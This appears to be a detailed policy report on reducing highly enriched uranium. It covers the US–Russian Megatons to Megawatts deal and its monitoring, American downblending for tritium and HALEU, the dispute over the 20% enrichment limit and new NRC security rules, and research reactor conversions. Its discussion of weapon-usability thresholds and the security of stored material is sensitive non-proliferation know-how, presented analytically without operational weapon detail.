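Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the purchase in 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and Western governments feared for the safety of its arsenal. The United States and Russia signed the agreement in February 1993. It set targets of 10 tonnes of HEU a year for five years and 30 tonnes a year after that, for an expected total of about $12 billion. Russia began with only about 6 tonnes in 1995 but reached 30 tonnes a year by the end of the decade.

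Trade law nearly stopped the deal. Timbie (2004), a State Department official, explains in the history *Energy from Bombs* that American uranium producers had already complained of cheap Soviet imports, and that in 1992 the Commerce Department demanded a deposit of 116% of the value of any uranium from Russia. An exemption covered the enrichment work, which made up two thirds of the blended LEU's value. The other third was the value of the natural uranium otherwise needed to make the LEU, and Russia could not sell this in the United States. Because it was not being paid for that third, Russia suspended shipments in 1998 for more than six months. Deliveries resumed after a 1999 agreement let Russia take back an equivalent amount of natural uranium.

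*Final Megatons to Megawatts Shipment Completes Historic Program* (2013), a statement by USEC, the American buyer, records the last shipment in December 2013. The fuel had supplied about 10% of American electricity. Pavlov and Rybachenkov put Russia's revenue at up to $17 billion.

Sources differ on how much LEU the 500 tonnes of HEU yielded. World Nuclear News gives 15,259 tonnes, while *End of an Era* (2013), by the nuclear fuel consultancy UxC, gives 14,446 tonnes. The higher figure exactly matches the formula's result for 90% HEU, 1.5% blendstock and a 4.4% product, so it may be a calculation rather than a measured total. A slightly more enriched product, averaging just under 4.6%, would account for the lower figure.

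### What the monitors could see

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) describes how American monitors followed the uranium through four Russian sites. Weapon parts arrived in sealed containers, and the monitors measured the uranium from outside because the parts' shapes were secret. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays at a characteristic energy, and a detector registers them at a rate proportional to the enrichment. After workers cut the metal into shavings, the monitors measured it again. They also watched the conversion to oxide and put American seals on the canisters before the canisters left for the next site. The monitors took 2,500 to 3,000 enrichment measurements a year. At the junctions where the gases met, automatic instruments continuously recorded the enrichment and flow in the pipes.

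Many of these measures came late. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), about a third of the LEU delivered by the end of 1998 had left Russia before the measures were in place at the plants concerned. The State and Energy Departments said this was deliberate, because they wanted the HEU blended and out of the country while negotiators worked out the details. Russia agreed to stronger measures in October 1996 in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries, but by mid-1999 only one of the three blending plants had the automatic instruments, and they were not yet in routine use. The *2005 Annual Health Physics Report for HEU Transparency Program* (Radev, 2006) mentions their installation at Seversk, the last of the three.

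Until then, the monitors could visit most sites only six times a year, for up to five days at a time, with 30 working days' notice. During these visits, Russian technicians operated the American detectors while the monitors watched. One plant, in the Urals, let them keep a permanent office with daily access. GAO found that the monitors could be confident weapons-grade uranium was going into the blend, but could not follow it through the whole process. In 1997 the monitors rejected one cylinder of LEU because it did not meet the agreement's requirements. The American buyer later paid for it under a separate contract.

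The monitors never saw a warhead being taken apart, because Russia did not admit them to its dismantlement plants. Measurements established that the containers held weapons-grade uranium, but the instruments on the pipes could not show whether HEU had ever been in a weapon. The monitors relied on Russian seals and paperwork for that history. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory concludes that the programme assured both governments that the uranium came from dismantled weapons, though the measurements alone could not prove this. The often-quoted figure of 20,000 warheads was calculated from the quantity of HEU, at 25 kilograms per warhead, rather than counted.

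This is a serious gap for arms control, since Russia could in theory have sold uranium from a storeroom and kept its warheads. It matters much less for theft, because a terrorist could use weapons-grade uranium from either source, and a thief could use neither once it was blended. The monitoring also covered only what Russia chose to sell. Rybachenkov told the Russian parliament in 1999 that, by Western estimates, the country would still have about 700 tonnes of HEU after the sales. Russia declined to extend the deal, and its officials said the nuclear energy industry would need any remaining surplus.

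### American downblending in 2026

The United States has blended down much of its own surplus. By 2018 it had blended down 159.7 tonnes of a planned 162, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States to down-blend HEU for tritium production* (2018). It is still blending down uranium, both for its weapons programme and for new kinds of reactor.

The first supplies fuel for making tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear warheads. Two Tennessee Valley Authority power reactors produce the tritium. Their fuel must be "unobligated", meaning free of any promise to a foreign country that the uranium will serve only peaceful purposes. The United States has had no plant able to enrich such uranium since 2013, so it makes the fuel by diluting old HEU. In 2018 a subsidiary of the nuclear contractor BWXT won a $505 million contract to blend down 20.2 tonnes,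 or about $25,000 per kilogram. A $122 million extension runs to June 2027, according to NS Energy. GAO reports that the NNSA expects to finish by 2027 and to have enough LEU for tritium until the early 2040s. This downblending makes HEU safe from thieves and also helps to maintain the arsenal.

The second stream produces HALEU for companies developing advanced reactors. Much of it is to come from the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Staff there blended HEU down to make more than 300 tonnes of LEU between 2003 and 2011, according to Nuclear News' *Savannah River Site could produce 3.1 MT of HALEU* (2025). In February 2026 the government announced that the site would again recover uranium from used reactor fuel. The Department of Energy estimates in *DOE’s Office of Environmental Management Restarts Uranium Recovery in South Carolina* (2026) that the fuel stored there holds enough HEU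 for up to 19 tonnes of HALEU.

A site manager quoted in Weapons Complex Monitor's *Savannah River to supply 22.8 tons of uranium for DOE* (2026) expected repairs to take until about July 2026, the first production cycle to start in October 2027 and the first shipment to leave in January 2028. The Energy Department told GAO that it would have about 21.2 tonnes of HALEU from all its sources by the end of 2028, which looks ambitious if Savannah River is to provide most of it. Demand is already higher, at 49 tonnes according to the site manager, and GAO doubts that the department can supply even the eight companies to which it made conditional promises in 2025. A third round of promises, in July 2026, added a NASA mission to Mars and a small reactor for the Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026).

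This stream protects against theft less than the tonnage suggests. HALEU needs so little dilution that 19 tonnes of it would use up only about 4 tonnes of HEU at 93%, or somewhat more at the lower enrichments found in used fuel. Recovery also separates the HEU from the radioactive fuel that now surrounds it, which makes the uranium easier to use, so the site has to protect it closely until it is blended.

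### Who else wants the uranium

A country can declare HEU surplus to weapons needs without blending it down. In 2005 the United States declared 200 tonnes surplus. According to GAO, 160 tonnes went to the navy as fuel for submarines and aircraft carriers, 20 tonnes to research reactors and medical isotope production, and only 20 tonnes to downblending. The navy's share would be enough for 6,400 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms each. It should last until the 2050s, and someone has to guard it until the navy uses it.

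The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, accused the Energy Department of needlessly delaying downblending. Its report *No More Excuses for Failing to Downblend*, written after the Russian programme ended, said the department's blending had fallen from 20 tonnes a year to 2 or 3, and that at this rate the declared surplus would last until 2030. POGO blamed slow dismantlement of weapon components. According to POGO, the department replied that only one commercial firm was licensed to do the work. POGO answered that another commercial plant and two government sites could do it too.

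The licensing argument was a weak defence of the pace, because Savannah River had been blending HEU until 2011. But the forecast was also too pessimistic about the HEU actually assigned to blending, nearly all of which had been blended by 2018. The remaining dispute is over how much HEU the government should keep, and its case there is stronger because unobligated HEU is hard to replace. The NNSA estimates that its new enrichment programme will cost about $140 billion through 2105, and each tonne it blends for commercial reactors means the new plants must be ready sooner.

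The navy would need less HEU if its reactors could run on LEU, as French and Chinese naval reactors do. Terryn, who favours the change, cites a task force that expected development to take 10 to 15 years and wanted research to begin by 2017. The navy's reactor office said in 2014 that such a reactor might be possible, but warned of higher costs, lower performance and the need to refuel ships mid-life. Under current plans, the navy will keep using HEU, and the NNSA intends to convert its Tennessee plant to produce more of it from about 2049.

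## Choosing the enrichment limit

Anyone who blends down HEU has to choose how far to dilute it. Most developers of advanced reactors want fuel enriched to 19.75%, because at 20% it would legally count as HEU. Five American specialists argued in *Science* in June 2024 that the 20% limit is too high for power reactors, which would hold far more of this fuel than research reactors ever did.

### Where the 20% line came from

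The line dates from 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. More enriched fuel allows a smaller core and a more intense supply of neutrons, so there was a reason to go as high as possible without spreading the bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear policy, consulted the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, quotes the resulting advice from Lawrence Hafstad, a senior official at the commission. Hafstad reported that uranium at 10% was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and recommended exporting nothing above 20%. Between 10% and 20%, a formula would limit how much any one country could hold:

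Maximum kilograms of uranium = 2 / C^1.7

C is the enrichment as a fraction, so the limit was 100 kilograms at 10% and 31 kilograms at 20%. The original rule therefore restricted both enrichment and quantity. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) add in *Science* that the commission chose 20% over 10% partly because reactors using less enriched fuel would have cost more.

The United States later dropped the limit on quantity. During the Cold War, it and the Soviet Union also ignored the limit on enrichment, supplying about forty countries with research reactors that ran on weapon-grade uranium. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, led to a revival of the 20% limit for new exports. The IAEA came to class all uranium below 20% as "indirect use" material, meaning someone would have to enrich it further to use it in a weapon.

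American security rules followed a similar course. After a study in the mid-1960s, the commission exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20% from its domestic security rules, and in 1979 the NRC made 20% the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium. The reasons are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that officials saw little danger because HALEU was rare, a single research reactor held too little for a weapon, and simultaneous thefts from several reactors seemed implausible. The commission's industry advisers also expected most future reactors to run on plutonium, which would have made HALEU look like a minor risk.

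The bare critical mass of uranium rises steadily as enrichment falls, and below about 6% no quantity of uranium can sustain the fast chain reaction that a bomb needs. The 20% limit is on a steep part of this curve, but nothing changes abruptly there, so 19% or 21% would have been nearly as defensible.

The legal category, however, changes abruptly at 20%. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% contain 5 kilograms of uranium-235, which puts them in Category I of the IAEA's table. At 19.75%, the same amount of uranium-235 comes in 25.3 kilograms of uranium, which fall in Category III. A fixed limit is still useful because inspectors can check it with one measurement, but it is a poor guide to how much safer the uranium just below it is.

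### The case for a lower limit

Kemp and colleagues include Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Using a simple public formula from the Manhattan Project, they estimate that uranium enriched above about 12% could be made into a practical weapon. They accept that such a weapon would need much more uranium than one made from HEU and would be harder to design, but they see no convincing reason it could not be built.

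Their policy argument depends mainly on quantity. The US government is funding more than ten reactor concepts whose cores would contain several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. In 2018 the American nuclear industry's lobbying group asked for over a hundred tons a year by the late 2020s. If HALEU is usable in weapons, a single reactor might contain enough for a bomb. Computer tools that help with weapon design have also spread, which makes control of the material more important.

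The article covers theft by terrorists and diversion by governments. Most countries cannot enrich uranium, so today they cannot turn fresh power-reactor fuel into a weapon. Kemp and colleagues argue that if HALEU became a standard fuel, these countries could be "only days away from a bomb" without needing an enrichment plant, which would give others warning.

They propose keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12% enrichment or, if developers insist on higher enrichments, giving Category I protection to any quantity large enough to matter. Category I protection is meant to prevent theft, while Category II, the current standard for HALEU, is meant to detect it early. They also ask Congress to order a new study by the weapons laboratories, with outside review because the Energy Department promotes HALEU and so has a conflict of interest.

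### How hard it would be

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, doubt that the formula works for uranium this dilute, because they think its simplifications of how a weapon behaves break down for HALEU. When they apply it to a large enough mass of 6% uranium, it also predicts a substantial explosion, though Kemp and colleagues themselves regard the mass needed at such enrichments as prohibitive. The formula alone therefore cannot establish the enrichment below which a weapon is impractical. This is a good objection to the 12% figure, but it does not show that 19.75% is safe.

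The two sides also draw different conclusions from the 1984 congressional testimony of J. Carson Mark, who led weapon design at Los Alamos for decades. Kemp and colleagues cite Mark as confirming that uranium is usable in weapons down to 10%. Cosgrove and Read quote more of the testimony, in which Mark said this was possible to imagine "on paper" but called the penalties "quite tremendous". Mark also warned against treating all HEU alike and was willing to consider 50% fuel for research reactors. The fuller quotations suggest that the difficulty changes gradually with enrichment, with no clear line between safe and dangerous levels, which equally weakens the cases for 12% and 20% as firm boundaries.

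Cosgrove and Read say that nobody without access to classified information can properly measure the difficulty. As far as they know, no weapons laboratory has tested this kind of HALEU device. They support a new study but object to Kemp and colleagues announcing in advance that it should lead to a lower limit.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, made the same objection in an open letter to *Science*. It also said the article calls uranium "weapons-usable" merely because it has a finite critical mass. That is unfair, since Kemp and colleagues put the practical limit at about twice the enrichment where the critical mass becomes finite. The Society's point that fuel form matters is stronger. It says some advanced fuels cannot be turned into a weapon, but gives no analysis to support this.

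### How much margin is enough

People who agree on the difficulty can still disagree about how much risk to accept. Cosgrove and Read compare HALEU with reactor-grade plutonium, which the United States has used in a successful nuclear test. Governments tolerate the risk from that plutonium because removing it would probably mean giving up uranium-fuelled nuclear power. Cosgrove and Read see no reason to hold HALEU to a higher standard. But the plutonium in spent fuel is dilute and radioactive and has to be chemically separated, whereas fresh HALEU is not highly radioactive. The comparison therefore shows only that some risk is tolerable.

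The American Nuclear Society writes that research reactors around the world have used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone tried to divert it. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel replied that the standards date from a time when reactors held only small quantities (*Science*, 31 January 2025, quoted in Maize, *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*). Their reply is strong, because a clean record with amounts too small for a weapon is little evidence of how safe much larger amounts would be.

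The Society also thinks any change should go through the IAEA. It warns that if the United States acted alone, the country and its allies would find it harder to meet their shared non-proliferation goals. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel replied that treaties make nuclear security each state's responsibility, and that the United States has often shaped international standards by doing the early studies. Hafstad's limit on quantity was an example. An American rule for American sites would not prevent later agreement at the IAEA, but it would do little to reduce the risk that other governments would divert material until they adopted the rule too.

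### What a lower limit would cost

Kemp and colleagues say an enrichment threshold of 10 to 12% would let many designs go ahead with "only modest economic consequences". Cosgrove and Read traced this claim to the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors, which produce about 1 to 10 megawatts of electricity. One analysis there found little economic reason to run microreactors so long on one load of fuel that they need more than about 10% enrichment. It did not cover larger reactors or other types.

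A lower enrichment limit would affect some reactor designs much more than others. Very small cores lose many neutrons through their surface and need more uranium-235 to make up for it. Reactors that use TRISO fuel, made of coated particles less than a millimetre across, also lose neutrons to uranium-238, but they can run very hot, which is useful for industry, and their fuel survives severe accidents. According to Cosgrove and Read, the larger TRISO reactors should manage with uranium enriched to less than 10%, but the smaller ones would not be viable at that level.

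Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons, would be affected most. They need a high concentration of fissile material, and if that material is uranium, it has to be enriched above 12%. Lyman told Maize that Natrium, a 345-megawatt fast reactor from Bill Gates's company TerraPower, would use uranium averaging 18.5%, and that Oklo's smaller Aurora would use 19.75%.

A strict limit could push developers of such reactors towards plutonium, the traditional fuel for fast reactors. Cosgrove and Read doubt that this would reduce the danger, and the figure of merit supports them, since it ranks reactor-grade plutonium far above uranium enriched to 20%. Their criticism weakens the other proposal much less. That proposal would allow higher enrichments under Category I protection, which would add the cost of guards but not rule out any design on physical grounds.

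### The promised study

In January 2025, the NNSA's administrator, Jill Hruby, wrote in a letter to *Science* that reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form all matter in judging the risk (NNSA, 2025). She noted that all the published articles on both sides of the debate had recommended an evaluation by the NNSA, and said the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies. The agency already studied HALEU with its laboratories, but most of those reports were classified.

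Hruby left office later that month, when the administration changed. IPFM, which von Hippel co-founded, reported at the time that the study was still expected to go ahead. No committee or report appears to have been made public since, and it is unclear whether the NNSA ever commissioned the study. Governments and companies have continued to invest in HALEU without a public answer to the question both sides wanted studied.

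### Rules for HALEU sites

American regulators have kept HALEU in Category II but are moving to tighten the category's security requirements. The existing rules date from 1979. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered extra security at fuel plants with Category I and Category III material. No fuel plant held Category II material at the time, so the agency wrote no equivalent measures for it. Some research reactors did hold Category II material, and the agency dealt with them case by case.

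The NRC licensed the first such plant in February 2026, authorising TRISO-X, a subsidiary of the reactor developer X-energy, to make TRISO fuel in Tennessee (NRC 2026). The company had asked in 2023 to be exempt from parts of the physical security rules, according to NRC's *TRISO-X*. NRC staff concluded that the final application met the applicable regulations.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed new rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Sites with Category II material would have to detect intruders and thefts promptly, whereas the current standard is early detection. They would also have to delay a bulk theft long enough for response forces to obstruct the thieves and help recover the material. This requires more than detection but less than the Category I duty to prevent theft. Sites that comply with the current rules could keep their existing security programmes, because the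 NRC believes their approved plans already meet the new objectives.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) condemns most of the proposal but calls the HALEU provision a "bright spot". However, the provision would not cover fuel inside a power reactor's protected area, where the site follows separate rules against sabotage that the NRC regards as stricter. The same proposal would remove the minimum of ten armed responders at power reactors and, with the NRC's approval, let owners rely entirely on outside forces such as the local police. A full core of fresh HALEU could then have less protection than the reactor rules require today.

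The public comment period ended in July. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 12 January 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

### Picking a target

The target enrichment for blending down HEU affects how much LEU results, how easily a state could enrich it again, and how strictly sites must guard it. The figures below assume 93% enriched HEU blended with natural uranium.

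| Target | LEU from 1 kg of HEU | Work to turn that LEU back into 1 kg at 93% | IAEA category for a large stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.75% | 4.8 kg | 17 SWU | II |
| 12% | 8.2 kg | 25 SWU | II |
| Just under 10% | 10 kg | 28 SWU | III |
| 4.4% | 25 kg | 49 SWU | III |

For a state with an enrichment plant, lowering the limit from 19.75% to 10% less than doubles the work of enriching the uranium to weapons grade. The lower limit matters more against thieves and states without a plant, because they would have to use the uranium as it is.

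Customers also influence the choice. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) presents blending surplus HEU into HALEU for industry as part of the agency's support for American nuclear companies. Blending down to 10% would produce more LEU to sell, but a company whose reactor needs 19.75% couldn't use it.

Converting a research reactor from weapon-grade fuel to fuel enriched to 19.75% removes material that could be used directly in a bomb and leaves only a small amount of HALEU. The proposed limit of 10 to 12% applies to power reactors, so it would not prevent this conversion. A few fuel elements may contain too little uranium for even a skilled thief to make a weapon, but the total across several sites still matters, which is why Hafstad's formula counted everything a country held.

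A power reactor's core is a different case. One tonne of uranium at 19.75% is about 32 times what Hafstad would have let a country hold. Fuel plants need particular attention because they may supply several reactors and handle uranium as powder. If a large TRISO reactor can run on uranium enriched to less than 10%, its designers can avoid most of the dispute by choosing that fuel. Designers of a uranium-fuelled fast reactor do not have this option, so they should budget for Category I protection at the fuel plant, in transit and at the reactor, in case regulators later decide that HALEU needs it.

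## Converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel

Research reactors produce neutrons, which scientists use to study materials, test reactor parts and make medical isotopes. In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert these reactors from HEU to LEU, usually enriched to 19.75%.

Reactor designers liked HEU because it gives a compact core a high neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing a square centimetre each second. Higher flux makes experiments quicker, and some materials tests would take far too long without it.

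The same fuel worried security planners, because many research reactors have modest security and even their used fuel is often portable and still highly enriched. The most powerful reactors also refuel several times a year, so HEU has to be shipped to them repeatedly. According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), the United States had been supplying about 210 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year to its own research reactors and about 52 kilograms to foreign reactors and isotope producers. Together, these amounts are enough for about ten bombs a year by the IAEA's measure.

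### From feasibility study to new core

A conversion begins with a feasibility study, in which physicists model the core with LEU and calculate whether the reactor could still run safely and do its work. They then need a suitable fuel. The American programme accepts a fuel assembly, the bundle of plates or rods that operators load as one unit, only if it meets three conditions:

- It is qualified, meaning that it has survived irradiation tests and a regulator could license it.
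- A commercial manufacturer sells it.
- It suits the particular reactor, which must stay safe, use no more assemblies a year than before, and keep roughly its old performance and costs.

Once the owner decides to convert, engineers write the safety analysis. They check that the control rods can still shut the reactor down and the cooling water can still carry the heat away. They usually keep the old shape of the fuel and its cooling channels so that decades of operating experience still apply. The regulator reviews the analysis, sends questions and eventually grants a licence. Meanwhile, the operator orders the fuel.

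Some operators replace the whole core at once, while others swap a few assemblies at each refuelling, which can take years. Afterwards they measure how the new core behaves and compare the results with the calculations and with the old core. Finally, they send the old HEU away. To encourage conversion, the United States has long offered to take back fuel it supplied. The National Academies estimate that the steps up to loading the new fuel generally take less than nine years if a suitable fuel already exists.

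### Fitting in more uranium

When enrichment falls from 93% to 19.75%, a fuel assembly needs about 4.7 times as much uranium (93/19.75) to hold the same amount of uranium-235.

Even that is too little, because the added uranium-238 absorbs neutrons that would otherwise keep the chain reaction going. Other metals in the new fuel may absorb more, and some reactors have to run at higher power after conversion. To account for these effects, the National Academies multiply the amount by a further 1.2 to 2.0, depending on the reactor. Replacing one kilogram of HEU therefore takes between 5.6 and 9.4 kilograms of LEU, which raises the uranium-235 content from 0.93 kilograms to between 1.1 and 1.9.

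The extra fuel offsets part of the security gain. Using Hafstad's 1954 formula, the National Academies calculate that a bomb would need 13.6 times as much uranium at 20% enrichment as at 93%. They also assume that a converted reactor uses 4.4 times as much uranium as before, so the number of bombs' worth passing through it each year falls by about 70%. With the allowance for absorbed neutrons, the fall would be only about 30% to 60%. This comparison understates the benefit of conversion because it leaves out how much harder the less enriched uranium is to use in a weapon.

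A new reactor could have a larger core to hold the extra uranium. In an existing reactor, the experiments and the tubes that carry neutrons to instruments are built around the old core. The core has to stay the same size, so the fuel must hold more uranium in the same volume.

### Denser fuels

Many research reactors use thin plates of fuel clad in aluminium. Manufacturers make the usual type, called dispersion fuel, by mixing particles of a uranium compound with aluminium powder, then pressing and rolling the mixture into a solid layer. Particles can fill only about 50 to 55% of that layer before the plates become hard to make and more likely to fail. Adding more uranium beyond that limit without thickening the layer requires a denser compound or fuel without the aluminium filler.

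| Fuel | Grams of uranium per cubic centimetre | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-aluminium dispersion | Up to 1.7 with HEU in 1978, later 2.3 with LEU | Qualified |
| Uranium oxide dispersion | Up to 1.3 with HEU in 1978, later 3.2 with LEU | Qualified |
| Uranium silicide dispersion | 4.8 | Qualified and widely used |
| Uranium-molybdenum dispersion | 8 to 8.5 | In development for high-power reactors |
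| Uranium-molybdenum foil ("monolithic") | Up to 15.9 | In testing |

Silicide, a compound of uranium and silicon, made most of the medium-power conversions possible. But if the fuel layer stays the same thickness, silicide with 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre can replace only HEU fuel with up to about 0.85 grams (4.8 divided by 5.6). Replacing HEU fuel with 1.7 grams would take at least 9.6 grams, which is close to the 9 grams the National Academies give as the minimum for most of the high-performance American reactors.

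Uranium-molybdenum alloys are dense enough for these reactors but have been difficult to qualify. Early tests on small plates went well, but in 2003 full-sized plates of dispersion fuel bulged in two European tests. They bulged because the alloy had reacted with the aluminium around it and left large voids. Bulging plates can block the cooling water. The same reaction had begun in some of the small plates, which were too small to bulge.

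Adding silicon to the aluminium or coating the particles solved that problem, but the fuel began to swell quickly at a later stage for a different reason. By 2016 the tests supported using the fuel up to about two thirds of the irradiation that the four most demanding European reactors required. That was enough for one of them, the high-flux reactor at the Laue-Langevin Institute in France.

American developers chose the foil, which is a solid sheet of alloy inside aluminium cladding. In early tests the cladding separated from the foil, and a thin layer of zirconium between the two fixed this. The foil takes more steps to make than dispersion fuel. Its density is also fixed, so a manufacturer can change the amount of uranium in a plate only by changing the foil's thickness.

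### The Kyoto critical assembly

Kyoto University's conversion needed both kinds of dense fuel. The university's critical assembly is a very low-power reactor whose fuel researchers can rearrange to study different core designs. It has one "wet" core, which uses water to slow the neutrons, and two "dry" cores, which use solids such as graphite or polyethylene. The wet core ran on plates enriched to 93% and 45%. The dry cores used squares of 93% enriched fuel, two inches across and a sixteenth of an inch thick. At such low power, the fuel never becomes radioactive enough to hinder a thief much.

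*Conversion of Kyoto University Critical Assembly (KUCA) to Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (Unesaki, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025) traces the project to the early 2000s. A feasibility study found that the assembly could keep its capabilities with low-enriched uranium, and Japan and the United States committed to the conversion at the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. The university wanted to keep its course for graduate students, which more than 5,000 people had taken since 1975, and to avoid altering the control rods or the core tank.

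The two governments removed the old fuel first, taking out 45 kilograms of HEU by August 2022, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *All HEU removed from the Kyoto University Critical Assembly* (2022). Japan's regulator approved the manufacture of the replacement fuel a year later, and Framatome's CERCA plant in France began work in September 2023. For the wet core, it made silicide plates at 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre, with the same dimensions as the old ones. The first batch went to the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where staff moved it into different shipping containers and Japanese officials inspected it. It reached Kyoto in October 2024.

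The dry cores needed a new fuel. A Korean institute turned uranium-molybdenum alloy into powder, which CERCA mixed, pressed and enclosed in aluminium to make hundreds of fuel pieces, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). NNSA announced the cores' conversion in December 2025.

This order of events worked very well for security, because the HEU was gone two years before any new fuel arrived. But researchers and students lost the use of the assembly for years. It stopped in 2021, and the university had hoped to restart it by March 2026, but Kyoto University (2026) recorded zero operating hours for the year ending that month. In December 2025 NNSA was still waiting for the Japanese regulator to approve the restart. The university's larger research reactor, which had converted to LEU in 2010, closed in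 April 2026.

### What the count of 111 includes

NNSA described the Kyoto dry cores as its 111th conversion since 1978. The total combines reactors that switched to LEU, reactors that closed and factories that stopped using HEU to make medical isotopes. Kyoto appears twice because NNSA (2024) had already counted the wet core as number 110.

NNSA has not published a breakdown of the 111, but older figures give a good idea of it. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* divides an earlier total of 109 into 104 reactors and five isotope facilities, so the two Kyoto entries bring the number of reactors to 106. Argonne National Laboratory, which provides much of the programme's technical support, counts more than 70 reactors converted and nearly 30 confirmed shut down. The IAEA figures in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* are 71 and 28.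 Shutdowns therefore probably account for about 30 of the 111.

Shutdowns made up a larger share of the programme's total once the easier conversions were finished. The programme recorded 18 conversions and 6 shutdowns from 2004 to 2008, then 9 conversions and 17 shutdowns from 2009 to 2014. Seven of those 17 shutdowns were in Russia. The National Academies found that very few of the reactors had closed because of efforts to reduce HEU use. Most were obsolete, had run out of work or cost too much to keep. Counting shutdowns makes sense when measuring remaining demand, because a closed reactor no longer needs HEU, but it overstates how much the programme itself achieved.

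### HEU left behind

The count of converted reactors is also a poor guide to where the old fuel is. The American programme counts a reactor as converted once operators put the first LEU assembly into the core. The University of Michigan's Ford reactor reached that point in 1981, as the programme's first domestic demonstration. Operators took three more years to replace the rest of the core, and the used HEU stayed on campus until October 1987, so much the same material was there to steal for almost six years after the reactor counted as converted.

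Venezuela's RV-1 reactor was built in the 1960s under Atoms for Peace, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), and closed in the early 1990s, but its HEU stayed there for more than thirty years. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) describes the removal, which took place within months of the American operation that ousted President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The reactor's remaining HEU came to about 13.5 kilograms of uranium, roughly half of what the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Specialists from NNSA, the IAEA and the Venezuelan Institute for Scientific Research packed it into a spent fuel cask, and a British ship carried it to the United States, where it went to the Savannah River Site for processing and reuse. The speed of the work suggests that politics had been a bigger obstacle than engineering.

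Norway's remaining HEU has no such route out, so NNSA plans to blend it down in Norway. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes money to send a mobile system that would melt and dilute the material there. The total request for removal work is $68.9 million, up 83% from the year before.

The National Academies recommended in 2016 that the programme report conversions in progress separately from completed ones, and count a conversion as complete only when all the HEU has left the site. They also recommended separate figures for shutdowns and for the amount of HEU eliminated. These figures would measure the risk of theft much better than a single total.

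### Kazakhstan's graphite reactor

Some reactors need specially made fuel. Kazakhstan converted one of its research reactors, the IVG.1M, which first ran on LEU in 2022 and reached power in 2023. The country is now working on converting the IGR, which produces short, intense bursts of neutrons. The IGR's uranium is spread through blocks of graphite, so denser metal plates would not work in its core.

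*Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan, 2026) reports that Kazakh engineers showed American specialists full-sized experimental graphite blocks containing LEU at a January 2026 meeting. The two sides also visited the Ulba Metallurgical Plant to discuss making the fuel on an industrial scale, and agreed to calculate how small variations in the blocks would affect the reactor. The project has thus moved beyond the feasibility study but has not yet reached fuel production.

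### The American reactors still on HEU

For decades, the United States has asked other countries to give up HEU while using it in six high-performance reactors of its own. These are the reactors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho and its low-power companion; and the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Their cores are so compact and powerful that LEU silicide fuel with 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter would have severely reduced their performance under the original designs.

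The dates have slipped repeatedly. In 2009 the programme expected to qualify the uranium-molybdenum foil by 2011 and to finish every conversion in the world by 2018. By 2016 the worldwide target was 2035. The United States then planned to convert the MIT, Missouri and NIST reactors in about 2027, the Idaho reactors in 2029 and Oak Ridge in 2032. Failed tests and manufacturing problems caused part of the delay, and the programme had also added reactors to its list.

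That plan is now out of date too. Under it, full-sized plates would finish irradiation in late 2022 and complete test assemblies would follow by 2024. But Wilson, Bojanowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Advances in Research and Test Reactor Plate Stability for LEU Conversion* that inspectors were still checking the full-sized plates in autumn 2024. Qualification irradiations had begun, but complete assemblies were still to come, so the work was at least two years behind. The notice for the NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the agencies were still discussing how to qualify the fuel and who could make it. The Energy Department's 2027 request for the conversion programme gives no dates for the American reactors.

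Wilson and colleagues report that, in testing, no plate failed within the range of conditions planned for the first conversions. However, about half of the new American plates will be thinner than the ones they replace. Missouri's will be 1.1 millimetres thick instead of 1.3. Fast-flowing water could bend the thinner plates, so engineers at Oregon State University are preparing to test whole assemblies in a flow loop.

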